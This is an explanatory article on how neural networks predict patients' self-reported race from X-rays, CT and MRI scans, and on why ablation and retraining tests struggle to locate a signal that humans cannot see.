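# Locating Capabilities That Humans Cannot Perceive Inside Trained Models

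## The discovery that models can read race from X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, a CT scan or a mammogram, often very well, although radiologists know of no sign in these images that would let them do the same. Self-reported race is the racial category that patients state for themselves or that their hospital has on record. A team of radiologists and computer scientists led from Emory University in Atlanta brought the result to wide attention. They described it in a preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), and then published the peer-reviewed version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), in The Lancet Digital Health.

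Anyone who has the images and the records can confirm that the networks can read race from X-rays, but nobody has fully explained what in the images makes this possible. The case is therefore useful outside radiology as a test of how to locate a capability in a trained model when people lack that capability and so cannot check an explanation by looking.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that networks had already predicted age, sex, smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina. The Emory-led team began studying race because of a puzzle about fairness. Earlier work had found that networks for diagnosing chest X-rays wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones, even though the networks received only the image. One possible explanation was that the image itself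 reveals the patient's race, and the team set out to test this.

### How an image classifier learns

To a computer, a greyscale X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. An image classifier is a function that takes in this grid and returns a probability for each possible label. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, write the function for a yes-or-no label in two parts:

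$$\hat{y} = f(e(X;\theta);\,w)$$

Here $X$ is the image. The encoder $e$ uses a long series of simple operations, with millions of adjustable numbers $\theta$, to turn the image into a much shorter list of numbers called activations. In DenseNet-121, the network that Jabbour and colleagues used, the list has 1,024 entries. The last layer $f$ multiplies each activation by a weight from $w$, adds the results and converts the total into a probability $\hat{y}$.

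Training sets the values of $\theta$ and $w$. The correct label for each X-ray comes from the hospital record, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from that label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. An algorithm shifts $\theta$ and $w$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on one batch of images, then repeats this with the next batch, going through the whole training set several times. The researchers then measure performance on patients whose images they kept out of training.

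This procedure does not specify which property of the image the network should rely on. The network can lower the loss by using any pattern of pixels that correlates with the label, such as the shape of a bone or a metal marker that one hospital places in the corner of its films. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The people who train a classifier know the training images and labels and can measure how well it performs, but they do not choose how it connects the two and have no direct way to see the connection.

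For the race experiments, Banerjee and colleagues used standard network designs (ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 for chest X-rays) from a public software library, starting with weights already trained on everyday photographs. For the main chest X-ray model, they shrank the images to 320 by 320 pixels, flipped, rotated and zoomed them at random to add variety, and made 12 to 16 passes over the training set. A competent student could repeat this procedure, and the researchers concluded that the ability is easy to acquire and probably present in many medical imaging models whose makers never looked for it.

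### What the networks achieved

The team reported its results as AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a way of drawing the measure, but it has a simple meaning. Pick at random one patient who belongs to the class, say a patient recorded as Black, and one who does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gives the first patient the higher score:

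$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{in}}) > s(X_{\text{out}})\big)$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1.0 means that the model scores every member of the class higher than every non-member. With three racial categories, there are three AUCs, each comparing one category with the other two combined.

AUC differs from the percentage of correct answers. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, Black patients make up about 7 percent of the patients recorded as Asian, Black or White. A program that never labeled a patient Black would be right about whether a patient is Black about 93 percent of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5. Emory University's announcement described the models as "more than 90 percent accurate", which looks like an AUC above 0.9 turned into a percentage.

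Gichoya and colleagues trained separate models on three large chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR (from a Boston hospital), CheXpert, and a private set from Emory. They tested each model on held-out patients from its own collection (internal validation) and on the other two collections (external validation). They also trained models on chest CT scans from a national lung cancer screening trial, and on mammograms, neck X-rays and hand X-rays. The figures below are AUCs for identifying Black patients. The models for images other than chest X-rays classified patients only as Black or White, because those datasets had too few patients from other groups.

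| Images | Source of training data | Patients in source | AUC, same source | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC-CXR | 53,073 | 0.98 | 0.96 (CheXpert), 0.98 (Emory) |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | 65,400 | 0.98 | 0.96 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.97 (Emory) |
| Chest X-ray | Emory | 90,518 | 0.99 | 0.97 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.97 (CheXpert) |
| Chest CT | Lung screening trial | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 (Emory), 0.90 (Stanford) |
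| Mammogram | Emory | 27,160 | 0.81 | no test |
| Neck X-ray | Emory | 997 | 0.91 | no test |
| Hand X-ray | Digital Hand Atlas | 691 | 0.87 | no test |

The external tests on chest X-rays are the strongest evidence. A model that relied on something specific to the Boston hospital should do badly in Atlanta, but the Boston model's performance on Black patients was no lower there. Across all three racial categories, the external chest X-ray AUCs range from 0.91 to 0.98, with the lowest values for Asian patients at Emory, who make up less than 4 percent of that collection.

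The evidence is weaker for image types other than chest X-rays. The paper's abstract reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT and 0.81 for mammography, and describes all of them as holding under external validation. But the top of each range comes from internal tests. On CT scans from outside hospitals the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.90, and the team never tested the mammogram model outside Emory. The preprint gave the mammography AUC as 0.91 in one table and 0.84 in another, and the published paper gave 0.81. For hand X-rays, the published paper gives 0.87 in one table, with a confidence interval that ends at 0.89, and 0.91 in another. These problems don't undermine the main result, but the claim of "any body part, any scanner" is less well supported than the chest X-ray claim, so most later work has good reason to concentrate on chest X-rays.

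In the CT experiments, the model scored each slice of a scan separately, and the team then averaged the scores over the whole scan. Averaging raised the AUC on the Emory data from 0.80 for single slices to 0.87. The gain suggests that each slice carries some evidence of race and that this evidence is not identical across slices.

### A contrary result

Two years before the published paper, Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan had tried to predict race from chest X-rays with neural networks and mostly failed. They were studying shortcuts and wanted to know which patient attributes a network could detect in an X-ray. In patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure (1,296 people), their networks reached an AUC of 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity and 0.97 for the presence of a pacemaker, but only 0.66 for race (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Age alone predicted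 race with an AUC of 0.61 in the same data, so the researchers suspected that the network had found little more than the correlation between race and other attributes such as age.

Jabbour and colleagues had started their networks from weights trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then fine-tuned them on the Michigan patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that a mismatch between the labels at the two stages might have degraded performance, but they could not test this without access to the Michigan data. The explanation is not very convincing, since the same starting weights did no visible harm to the results for sex, obesity and pacemakers.

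A shortage of data seems the likelier cause. Only 9 percent of the Michigan patients were Black, so the way Jabbour and colleagues divided their data left roughly 75 Black patients for training and perhaps two dozen for testing. The MIMIC-CXR model trained on more than 5,000, and even the small hand X-ray model had over 200. The Michigan results for age also suggest a shortage of data. The AUC was 0.72 on the small cohort, but 0.90 and 0.95 when Jabbour and colleagues repeated the exercise on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They did not repeat it for race. The Michigan patients were also sicker than those in the large collections, which could have contributed.

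A high AUC on new patients shows that the information is in the image, but a low AUC shows only that one network, with one training set, failed to extract it. The same caution applies to another negative case that Banerjee and colleagues mention, a model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays that could not identify patients' race.

### What people can and cannot do

The claim that radiologists cannot tell race from an X-ray is supported by less evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. The preprint said the task is "not possible for human experts". The published version said only that it is "generally not understood to be possible", and attributed this to a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists". MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*, a university news article, returned to the unqualified claim, describing the task as something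 that "even the most seasoned physicians cannot do".

A reader study, in which radiologists guess patients' race from unlabelled images and have their answers scored, would settle whether humans can see race in X-rays. Neither version of the paper contains one. The paper's evidence is that the team itself failed to find a cue. Five radiologists examined heat maps of the models' behaviour and saw no consistent pattern, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, told MIT EECS that the team "could not come anywhere close to identifying a good proxy for this task". That is informative, but it doesn't show that radiologists can't tell race from the images, because people can sometimes sort things correctly without being able to say how they do it.

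Professional experience is also weak evidence, because radiologists have had little chance to learn the task. In the Emory University announcement, Gichoya describes radiology as "race agnostic" because nobody needs a patient's race to find a tumour or a fracture. Banerjee and colleagues add that radiologists do not routinely see that information. A radiologist may read a hundred thousand films in a career without once guessing a patient's race and learning whether the guess was right, whereas the networks received that feedback many thousands of times.

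The closest thing to a formal test, *Write It Like You See It* (2022), used nurses' notes stripped of explicit mentions of race rather than X-rays. In the study, led by MIT student Hammaad Adam, a model distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 on notes from MIMIC, a Boston hospital database. The researchers then showed 42 physicians ten of the notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients. The physicians were right 54 percent of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Those who claimed to have "some idea" did worse than the rest, at 40 percent.

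This is decent evidence that physicians cannot readily detect the signal in notes. It is weaker than it looks as a comparison between physicians and the model, because the researchers chose the ten notes by how the model performed on them: four it classified correctly, four it got wrong, and two on which it was undecided. The model would also have got about half of those notes right. It is unknown how physicians would do on a random sample, and even less certain how radiologists would do on X-rays, with or without practice. When people call the signal in X-rays imperceptible, the safest reading is that medicine has no name for it and experts do not report seeing it. Whether someone could learn to see it with training is an open question.

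### What kind of label race is

A network's success at predicting race from X-rays does not show that race is biological, and Gichoya and colleagues reject that interpretation. They define race as a "social, political, and legal construct", formed by how people identify themselves and how others see them, and they point out that genetic variation within racial groups exceeds the variation between them. They treat self-reported race as the right label because discrimination follows social identity rather than genetics.

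The way such labels are assigned shows their social character. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues (2011) had observers assign a race to 1,919 orthodontic patients in New Mexico from photographs, names and addresses. Observers agreed well on African and European Americans and less well on Asian, Hispanic and Native Americans. The patient's name was the indicator they most often agreed had mattered. In one of the comparisons of official records that Edgar and colleagues review, two data sources of the US veterans' health system agreed on more than 90 percent of African and European Americans but on only 23 percent of Native Americans.

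Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients, whom the datasets labelled inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse, such as Native Americans. In CheXpert, 28 percent of patients had no known race. The AUCs therefore measure how well a model separates two or three groups with fairly reliable labels, which is easier than classifying patients across the full range of American racial identity.

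A network can predict a social category from a chest X-ray because it needs only a correlation between the category and something in the image. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks that predicted from chest X-rays whether patients were married (AUC 0.65) and whether their insurance was Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes (AUC 0.70). Older and younger people differ in their bones as well as in marital status and insurance, so these predictions don't imply that marriage has an anatomical basis. Age alone predicted insurance with an AUC of 0.70, the same as the network achieved from the image.

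A confounder is a variable, like age in this example, that is linked to both the image and the label and so makes the label indirectly predictable. American racial categories correlate with differences in ancestry, income, diet, work, illness and the hospitals people attend, and any of these could leave traces in a scan. So could acquisition parameters, the settings and circumstances of the scan, such as the machine and the exposure. The team found that simple measures like body mass index and recorded diagnoses predicted race far less well than the images did. This is evidence against the most obvious confounders, but subtler ones or combinations of confounders could still explain the result.

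### Information, encoding and use

Much of the confusion about this finding comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

External tests show that chest X-rays contain information about race. That information can come from any source, including an accidental one. If a machine leaves a faint pattern on its images and the hospital that owns it serves mostly Black patients, the pattern counts here as information about race.

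Another question is whether a network encodes an attribute, meaning that somebody can read the attribute from its activations. A network trained to predict race must encode it, since its output does. The medically interesting case is a network trained for another purpose, such as detecting pneumonia, which might discard whatever it does not need. Banerjee and colleagues found that they could still read race from networks trained on other tasks.

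A network can encode an attribute without using it, because its layers can carry information that has no effect on its output. To show that the network uses the attribute, a researcher has to change or remove the encoded information and see whether the output changes.

Gichoya and colleagues do not always distinguish between a model's ability to recognise race and its use of that ability. They state that their work established no new disparities in how models perform, but later in the same paragraph they write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race and so produce different health outcomes. They had shown that models can recognise race, and other studies had shown that models perform unequally. Models' use of race could explain the unequal performance, but so could several other things, including differences in how doctors labelled the disease.

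The distinction also applies to the word "locate", which can mean two things. Input localization looks for the part or property of the image that carries the information, such as a region, texture or organ. Internal localization looks for the parts of the network's activations that represent the information, and checks whether the output depends on them. Either can succeed without the other. A researcher might find a direction in the 1,024 activations of DenseNet-121 that tracks race perfectly without knowing what it responds to in the X-ray. They could also establish that the lung fields carry the signal but not know how the network processes them.

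### The checking problem

People can judge an explanation of most image classifiers' outputs by looking, because they already know where the object is in the image. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and a heat map colours each region by its influence on that label. The explanation is plausible if the colour lies on the cat, but if it lies on the sofa, the classifier has probably learned to associate sofas with cats.

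For some medical attributes, heat maps highlight visible anatomy that people can examine. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps for their sex classifier highlighted breast tissue, as the researchers had expected, and also the shoulder blades, which they had not expected. The maps for age highlighted bones and joints, and the researchers proposed bone density as the cue. These interpretations could be wrong, but an anatomist can measure whether shoulder blades differ between men and women.

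A model's prediction of race is easy to check against the patient's record, but no one can check by eye whether a proposed feature is the one that conveys race. If a heat map highlights the upper left of the chest, no radiologist can say whether that is the right place, because none knows what the right place would look like. *Write It Like You See It* similarly notes that even a perfect method for highlighting influential words would not help experts who cannot tell which words convey race. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a diagnostic model relied on race and made errors for one group, a radiologist looking at the same image would therefore not notice.

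Cues are harder to identify in images than in text. Few physicians would have guessed that the phrase "family members" is a cue, but once an analysis finds it, anyone can count it. Among married women in the Boston data, it appeared in the notes of 22 percent of Black patients and 14 percent of White patients. A pattern spread thinly over a hundred thousand pixels has no name or boundaries, so researchers have to work out what the pattern is before they can count how often it appears.

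Researchers can still test indirectly where the signal lies. If someone suggests that it lies in the texture of the ribs, a researcher can remove that texture and measure how far the AUC falls, or measure the texture alone and see how well it predicts the label in new patients. Neither test requires a person to see the signal. Interpreting the result is harder than obtaining it, because a small fall in AUC could mean that the texture carries no signal or that the same information is available elsewhere in the image.

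## Removing parts of the image

An ablation is a test that removes or damages part of a network or its input. Gichoya and colleagues used ablations for much of their search for the signal that networks use to predict race from chest X-rays. They filtered, shrank, blurred and cut up X-rays, nearly all from MIMIC-CXR, and measured how well a network still performed. It could usually still predict race, sometimes from images that the team's radiologists did not recognise as X-rays. The team concluded that it could not isolate the signal.

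In some of these tests the team trained a new network on the altered images, and in others they gave altered images to a network trained on intact ones. The two designs test different things, but the team drew a single conclusion from both.

### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Broad contrasts, such as dark lungs beside a bright heart, have low spatial frequency, while rib edges and the grain of the image have high frequency. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own width, direction and strength. It places the broadest patterns at the centre of a grid and the finest towards the edge, so a circle around the centre separates coarse detail from fine.

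Banerjee and colleagues used such circles as filters. A low-pass filter deletes every pattern outside a circle of diameter $d$, leaving a blurry image, while a high-pass filter deletes those inside it, leaving only fine detail. They converted the filtered patterns back into images and trained a new DenseNet-121 on the images from each setting.

Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the diameter shrank to about 10, where the finest remaining pattern has only about five light-dark cycles across the whole image (or ten, if the diameter is really a radius, as in the caption to the preprint's graph). Networks trained on high-pass images did well up to a diameter of about 100, far beyond the point where any anatomy was visible.

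The team also kept or deleted single rings of the grid, which shows most clearly how the signal is spread across frequencies. The AUCs below are for identifying White patients.

| Ring (inner to outer diameter) | Only this ring kept | Only this ring deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25 to 50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 to 75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75 to 100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100 to 125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
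| 125 to 150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

A network can predict fairly well from almost any single ring, and it does not need any particular one. Even after the team deleted everything between 10 and 150, leaving only the coarsest and finest patterns, the AUC was 0.82.

Gichoya and colleagues correctly concluded that features relevant to race are present throughout the frequency spectrum, but there may be only a few such features. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of every frequency, so a single contour, such as the border of a bone, leaves traces in every ring of the spectrum. The filtering results would look much the same whether the signal was one edge in one place or a faint texture over the whole chest.

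Shrinking the images reduced performance gradually. The team trained a ResNet-34 at each of twelve sizes. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.98 at 512 by 512 pixels, 0.96 at 160 by 160, 0.92 at 80 by 80, 0.84 at 40 by 40 and 0.72 at 16 by 16. A chest film is roughly 40 centimetres across, so each pixel covers about 2.5 millimetres at 160 by 160, and detail finer than that added very little to the AUC.

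When chest X-rays were reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, the model still predicted race with an AUC of 0.63. Nobody could recognise a chest in such an image, which is just sixteen grey squares, each showing the average brightness of a sixteenth of the film. The result is striking but weak, because Jabbour and colleagues had predicted race about as well (0.61) from the ages of their Michigan patients, and sixteen averages could easily reflect a patient's build or the exposure of the film.

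The tests with noise and blur seem to contradict these results. When the team added random noise to the test images, the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.94 to 0.72, and when they blurred the images, it fell to 0.64. These figures come from a table in the preprint's supplement. The text of both versions gives higher figures across the three racial categories, 0.74 to 0.80 for noise and 0.64 to 0.72 for blur, and the discrepancy is unexplained. The loss is large on either set of figures. Yet blurring is a kind of low-pass filtering, and networks trained on low-pass images had done well. Images of 40 by 40 pixels, which also lack fine detail, gave an AUC of 0.84.

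### Retraining changes the question

The networks in the filtering and resolution tests had learned from altered images. The network in the noise and blur tests had learned from intact ones and met the damage for the first time when the team tested it. Write $T$ for the alteration, $f$ for a network trained on intact images $X$, and $f_T$ for a network trained on altered images $T(X)$. The two kinds of test then measure

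$$\text{fixed: } \text{AUC of } f(T(X)) \qquad\qquad \text{retrained: } \text{AUC of } f_T(T(X))$$

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.7 percent of intact test images correctly but only 0.5 percent of damaged ones. New networks trained on damaged photographs classified 63.5 percent of damaged test images correctly. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it in that form.

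A drop in a fixed network's performance is therefore hard to interpret. The network may have relied on what the researcher removed, or the altered image may be so unlike its training data that its output becomes erratic. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with sixteen inputs, only four of them informative. When they removed the uninformative inputs first, the fixed model soon got worse, while retrained models held steady until the researchers had removed 75 percent of the inputs and started removing the informative ones.

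Retraining removes this problem but introduces another, which matters more for locating a capability. Suppose a network predicts race entirely from the collarbones, and the ribs carry the same information. If a researcher erases the collarbones and trains a new network, accuracy won't fall, because the new network learns to use the ribs. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the original network didn't use the collarbones.

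Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, put the point in terms of information theory. Performance after retraining is a stand-in for $I(T(X);Y)$, the mutual information between the altered image $T(X)$ and the label $Y$, or how much knowing the altered image reduces uncertainty about the label. The original network $f$ does not appear in that expression. In their simplest example, the image has two pixels and the label is a copy of the first. Always deleting the first pixel, without using any network, lowers retrained performance more than deleting whichever pixel a given explanation of the network marks as important.

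Their experiments also showed that the shape of the deletion affects the result. On a standard set of bird photographs, deleting half of the pixels at random left accuracy after retraining at 0.71, but deleting one random rectangle of the same area lowered it to 0.28. When deletions are scattered, a network can recover the missing information from neighbouring pixels.

Good performance is fairly clear to interpret. It shows that the altered images still contain the information if the network was retrained, or that the network can do the task without whatever the researcher removed if it was fixed. Poor performance is ambiguous in both designs, since a retrained network may also fail for lack of data or training.

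### Bones, lungs and slices

Bone density was an obvious possible explanation for how the networks identified race, because studies have found higher average bone mineral density in Black than in White Americans, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. Banerjee and colleagues capped the brightness of every pixel at 60 percent of the maximum and trained new networks on the capped images. The AUC for Black patients was 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 on CheXpert. Gichoya and colleagues took this as evidence that the information about race is not in the brightest pixels, such as those in bone.

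The cap removes differences in brightness above a certain level, so the result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the network measures how bright the densest bone is. But the cap does not remove bones, since their outlines can survive as edges and thinner bones may never reach the cap. The team acknowledged that it had no way to check whether bone remained in the images. Because these networks were new, the result also does not show how far the original one relied on bone.

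The AUC on the capped images was also slightly higher than the 0.94 that the same type of network achieved on intact MIMIC-CXR images. This is probably because results vary by a couple of hundredths between training runs, since capping is unlikely to have made race easier to detect. If so, differences of that size elsewhere in these experiments mean little.

To test the lungs, the team kept the race network fixed and ran it on 2,713 X-rays in which a separate program had outlined the lungs. One set of images showed only the lungs, and the other showed everything else. Across the three racial categories, the AUCs were 0.93 to 0.94 for intact images, 0.85 to 0.87 without the lungs, and 0.68 to 0.74 with only the lungs. The network can thus do fairly well without the lung fields. A comparison with disease detection shows why it would be premature to conclude that the lungs contain less of the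 signal.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, in about 93,000 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset. They trained on five versions of the images (intact, lungs removed, lungs only, and two versions that used a rectangular box instead of the exact lung outline) and also tested networks on versions they hadn't been trained on. For all five conditions, networks trained on intact images did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs. On exact cut-outs of the lungs, their AUC for some conditions, including pneumonia, was near or below 0.5, which is chance level.

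Pneumonia is a lung disease, so the lungs must contain evidence of it, even though the networks did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone. Sourget and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned shortcuts elsewhere in the image. They also note that a mask can distort what a network computes near the mask's edge, and that some of the relevant anatomy lies just outside the lung outline. Performance recovered when they widened the outline. The race network also did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone, possibly for the same reasons.

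Retraining on masked images did not show where the signal for pneumonia was either. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a box over the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 from birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam alone. Masking can locate a signal that is confined to one place, as it did for glaucoma in photographs of the retina. Glaucoma is diagnosed from the optic disc, and networks trained and tested on images without the disc performed close to chance (0.58, or 0.44 when the mask was a box), while those given only the disc reached 0.78.

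The CT experiment needed no masking because a CT scan already consists of separate cross-sections of the body. The team compared the network's performance on slices from the top, middle and bottom of the chest and found it was similar in all three. That rules out a cue confined to one height, such as the shoulders. The team did not test the skin, fat, bone and organs within a slice separately, so we don't know where in each slice the cue lies.

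### The nine-patch grid

In the most systematic test, Banerjee and colleagues divided each MIMIC-CXR image into a three-by-three grid of equal patches. In one version, they blacked out a single patch and trained a network on the rest. In the other, they kept only one patch, enlarged it to the size of the full image and trained a network on that. They repeated both versions for all nine positions. The AUCs are for telling White patients from all others.

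| Row of the grid | Patch removed: left | centre | right | Patch alone: left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

One purpose of the test was to rule out the metal markers in the corners of the films as an explanation for the model's performance, and it does this well. Blacking out any corner left the AUC at 0.91, and the best single patch was the top centre, where a corner marker would not normally appear.

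The signal is widespread, but it is clearly stronger towards the top of the chest. Single patches, each one ninth of the image, gave AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 in the top row. The other six patches reached 0.82 at best, and the bottom centre only 0.60. Gichoya and colleagues write that "in most cases" one ninth of the image performed almost identically to the whole, which is harder to accept because it describes only the top row.

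How much do the patches duplicate one another? A rough calculation gives an idea. Suppose that the score from patch $i$ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each group, with the same variance in both, and that the two averages lie $d_i$ standard deviations apart. The difference between the scores of two random patients, one from each group, then has mean $d_i$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

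$$\text{AUC}_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad z_i = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_i) = \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the patches are also independent of one another within each group, the squared separations add up, and the best possible combination of all nine has

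$$\text{AUC}_{\text{combined}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}\right)$$

An AUC of 0.88 corresponds to $z = 1.175$, so $z^2 = 1.38$. For an AUC of 0.60, $z^2$ is only 0.06. The nine values of $z^2$ sum to 7.27, whose square root is 2.70. Nine independent patches with these AUCs would therefore predict race almost perfectly, with a combined AUC of $\Phi(2.70) \approx 0.997$.

The networks that had eight of the nine patches reached only about 0.91, which corresponds to $z^2 = 1.80$. The top centre patch alone supplies 1.38 of that. The other eight would have added 5.9 if they were independent, but the top centre patch already seems to contain nearly all of their information.

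The better evidence of overlap between patches is that the observed AUC is far below 0.997, the combined AUC expected if the patches were fully independent. The near-constant AUCs in the removal half of the table are weaker evidence. Even with fully independent patches, deleting the best one would lower the combined AUC only to 0.992, because the AUC has almost no room to move near its maximum.

The size of the overlap depends on which figure is used for the whole image, because the patch experiment has no control run with nothing removed. The figure of 0.91 is probably close, since networks in the filtering experiments also levelled off at 0.91 when the filter removed almost nothing. But the same type of network reached 0.94 on intact images elsewhere in the preprint, and a ResNet-34 reached 0.98. If the whole-image figure were 0.94, the other eight patches would add about 1.0 to the best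 one, and if it were 0.98 they would add about 2.8, both well short of 5.9.

The other assumptions also hold only approximately. "All others" combines Black and Asian patients, whose scores may not form a single bell curve. The calculation also depends on the network combining the parts of the whole image efficiently, so some of the shortfall could come from poor training instead of overlap. Finally, it leaves out any cue that exists only in the relation between patches, such as the proportions of the chest. Such a cue would raise the AUC of the whole image and make the overlap look smaller than it is.

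The CT results support the same conclusion. Averaging over the roughly 330 slices of an Emory scan raised the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.87, so by the same calculation those slices are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

This much overlap suggests a property that affects much of the body or image at once, such as build, tissue composition or exposure. It could also mean that several local features vary together from patient to patient, and the calculation does not distinguish between these explanations.

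### Which test answers which question

The table groups the chest X-ray tests by design. "Information" tests show what the altered images still contain. "Reliance" tests give evidence about what the original network needs, though a drop in performance may only reflect how unfamiliar the altered images look.

| Alteration | Network | AUC | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ring of frequencies kept | Retrained | 0.75 to 0.87 | Information |
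| Image shrunk to 160 by 160 | Retrained | 0.95 to 0.96 | Information |
| Image shrunk to 4 by 4 | Retrained | 0.63 to 0.66 | Information |
| Bright pixels capped | Retrained | 0.94 to 0.96 | Information |
| One patch removed | Retrained | 0.90 to 0.91 | Information |
| One patch kept | Retrained | 0.60 to 0.88 | Information |
| Noise added | Fixed | 0.64 to 0.72 | Reliance |
| Image blurred | Fixed | 0.59 to 0.64 | Reliance |
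| Lungs removed | Fixed | 0.85 to 0.87 | Reliance |
| Only lungs kept | Fixed | 0.68 to 0.74 | Reliance |

The CT comparison and the test that covered regions marked by heat maps also used fixed networks. Every alteration in the fixed group lowered performance, some severely. The impression that networks can still predict race after almost any alteration comes mainly from the retrained group.

Gichoya and colleagues overstate their result when they write that neither reduced resolution nor "the addition of noise" mitigated the ability to detect race. Their supplementary table shows that noise lowered the AUC from 0.94 to about 0.7. A network trained on noisy images might well have regained the lost performance, but they report no such test.

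Whether retraining is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. Gichoya and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could remove race from X-rays before training a diagnostic model. Retraining is the right design for that question, because the developers would train on the altered images, and the results suggest that removing race would be difficult. But tests with retrained models can't establish which part of the signal a particular trained network uses, because they only show the places where it could have found the signal.

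### A partial success in heart scans

Ablation gave a much clearer result on MRI scans of the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) studied segmentation programs, which trace the outlines of the heart's chambers so that doctors can measure them. Earlier work had found that these programs were less accurate for Black patients when most of the training data came from White patients. The researchers wanted to know how the two groups' scans differed.

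The experiment used scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with the two groups matched by age and sex. All the scans came from one site and one model of scanner. A ResNet-18 learned to classify race as Black or White from a single cross-section, with ten training runs on each of several versions of the images. The results are accuracies, and guessing would give 0.5.

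| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.959 |
| Whole image with the heart blurred | 0.913 |
| Experts' outlines of the heart, without the image | 0.742 |
| Image cropped to the heart | 0.554 |

Blurring the heart reduced accuracy only slightly, while removing everything except the heart eliminated nearly all of it. No test on chest X-rays gave such a lopsided result. Lee and colleagues trained a new network for each version, so the comparison tests what information the images contain. Their evidence about the original network comes from heat maps. The strongest activation lay on image artefacts in 50 percent of test images, on anatomy outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, in 42 percent, and on the heart in only 6 percent. The remaining 2 percent showed no clear focus. King's College London, where the researchers work, tells general readers that the model "wasn't actually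 focusing on the heart itself", which fairly describes these maps.

The type of image probably explains much of the difference from chest X-rays. Each pixel of an X-ray sums up everything the beam passed through, so the area labelled "lung" also contains skin, fat, muscle and ribs from the front and back of the chest, and no mask can separate them. An MRI cross-section shows a slice of the body 8 millimetres thick in which fat, muscle and heart lie side by side, so cropping to the heart removes most of the fat.

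It also helped that the researchers compared two groups of equal size, matched for age and sex, and started from a specific division that experts had already drawn by hand. The small number of volunteers may have made the result look cleaner than it is, because a network trained on a few hundred people will miss weak signals that one trained on 50,000 would find.

The results show a sign of this. The outlines alone gave an accuracy of 0.742, but the cropped images, which show the hearts that the experts outlined, gave only 0.554. Some of the gap could come from the heart's position in the frame, which the outlines preserve and the crop discards. But the heart's shape and size are visible in both, so the network trained on crops may have missed information that was there. Even 0.742 may be an underestimate, because the outline network started from random weights while the others started from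 weights trained on photographs, according to the supplement to the preprint by Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024). The heart region probably carries more of the signal than 0.554 suggests.

The location the study found is also rather broad, since "outside the heart" covers most of the picture. The researchers name differences in body fat as a likely cause, based on the heat maps and earlier research on body composition, but they did not remove or test the fat on its own. Some of the artefacts are "ghosts", faint repeated echoes of the skin and fat layers, so a heat map that marks one may still be marking fat. Other artefacts could reflect the scanner. By chance, the White volunteers were scanned in earlier years on average, and small changes to the scanning protocol could have left a trace. When Lee and colleagues matched the groups by year, the gap in segmentation quality stayed the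 same, but the rerun they describe did not include the race classifier.

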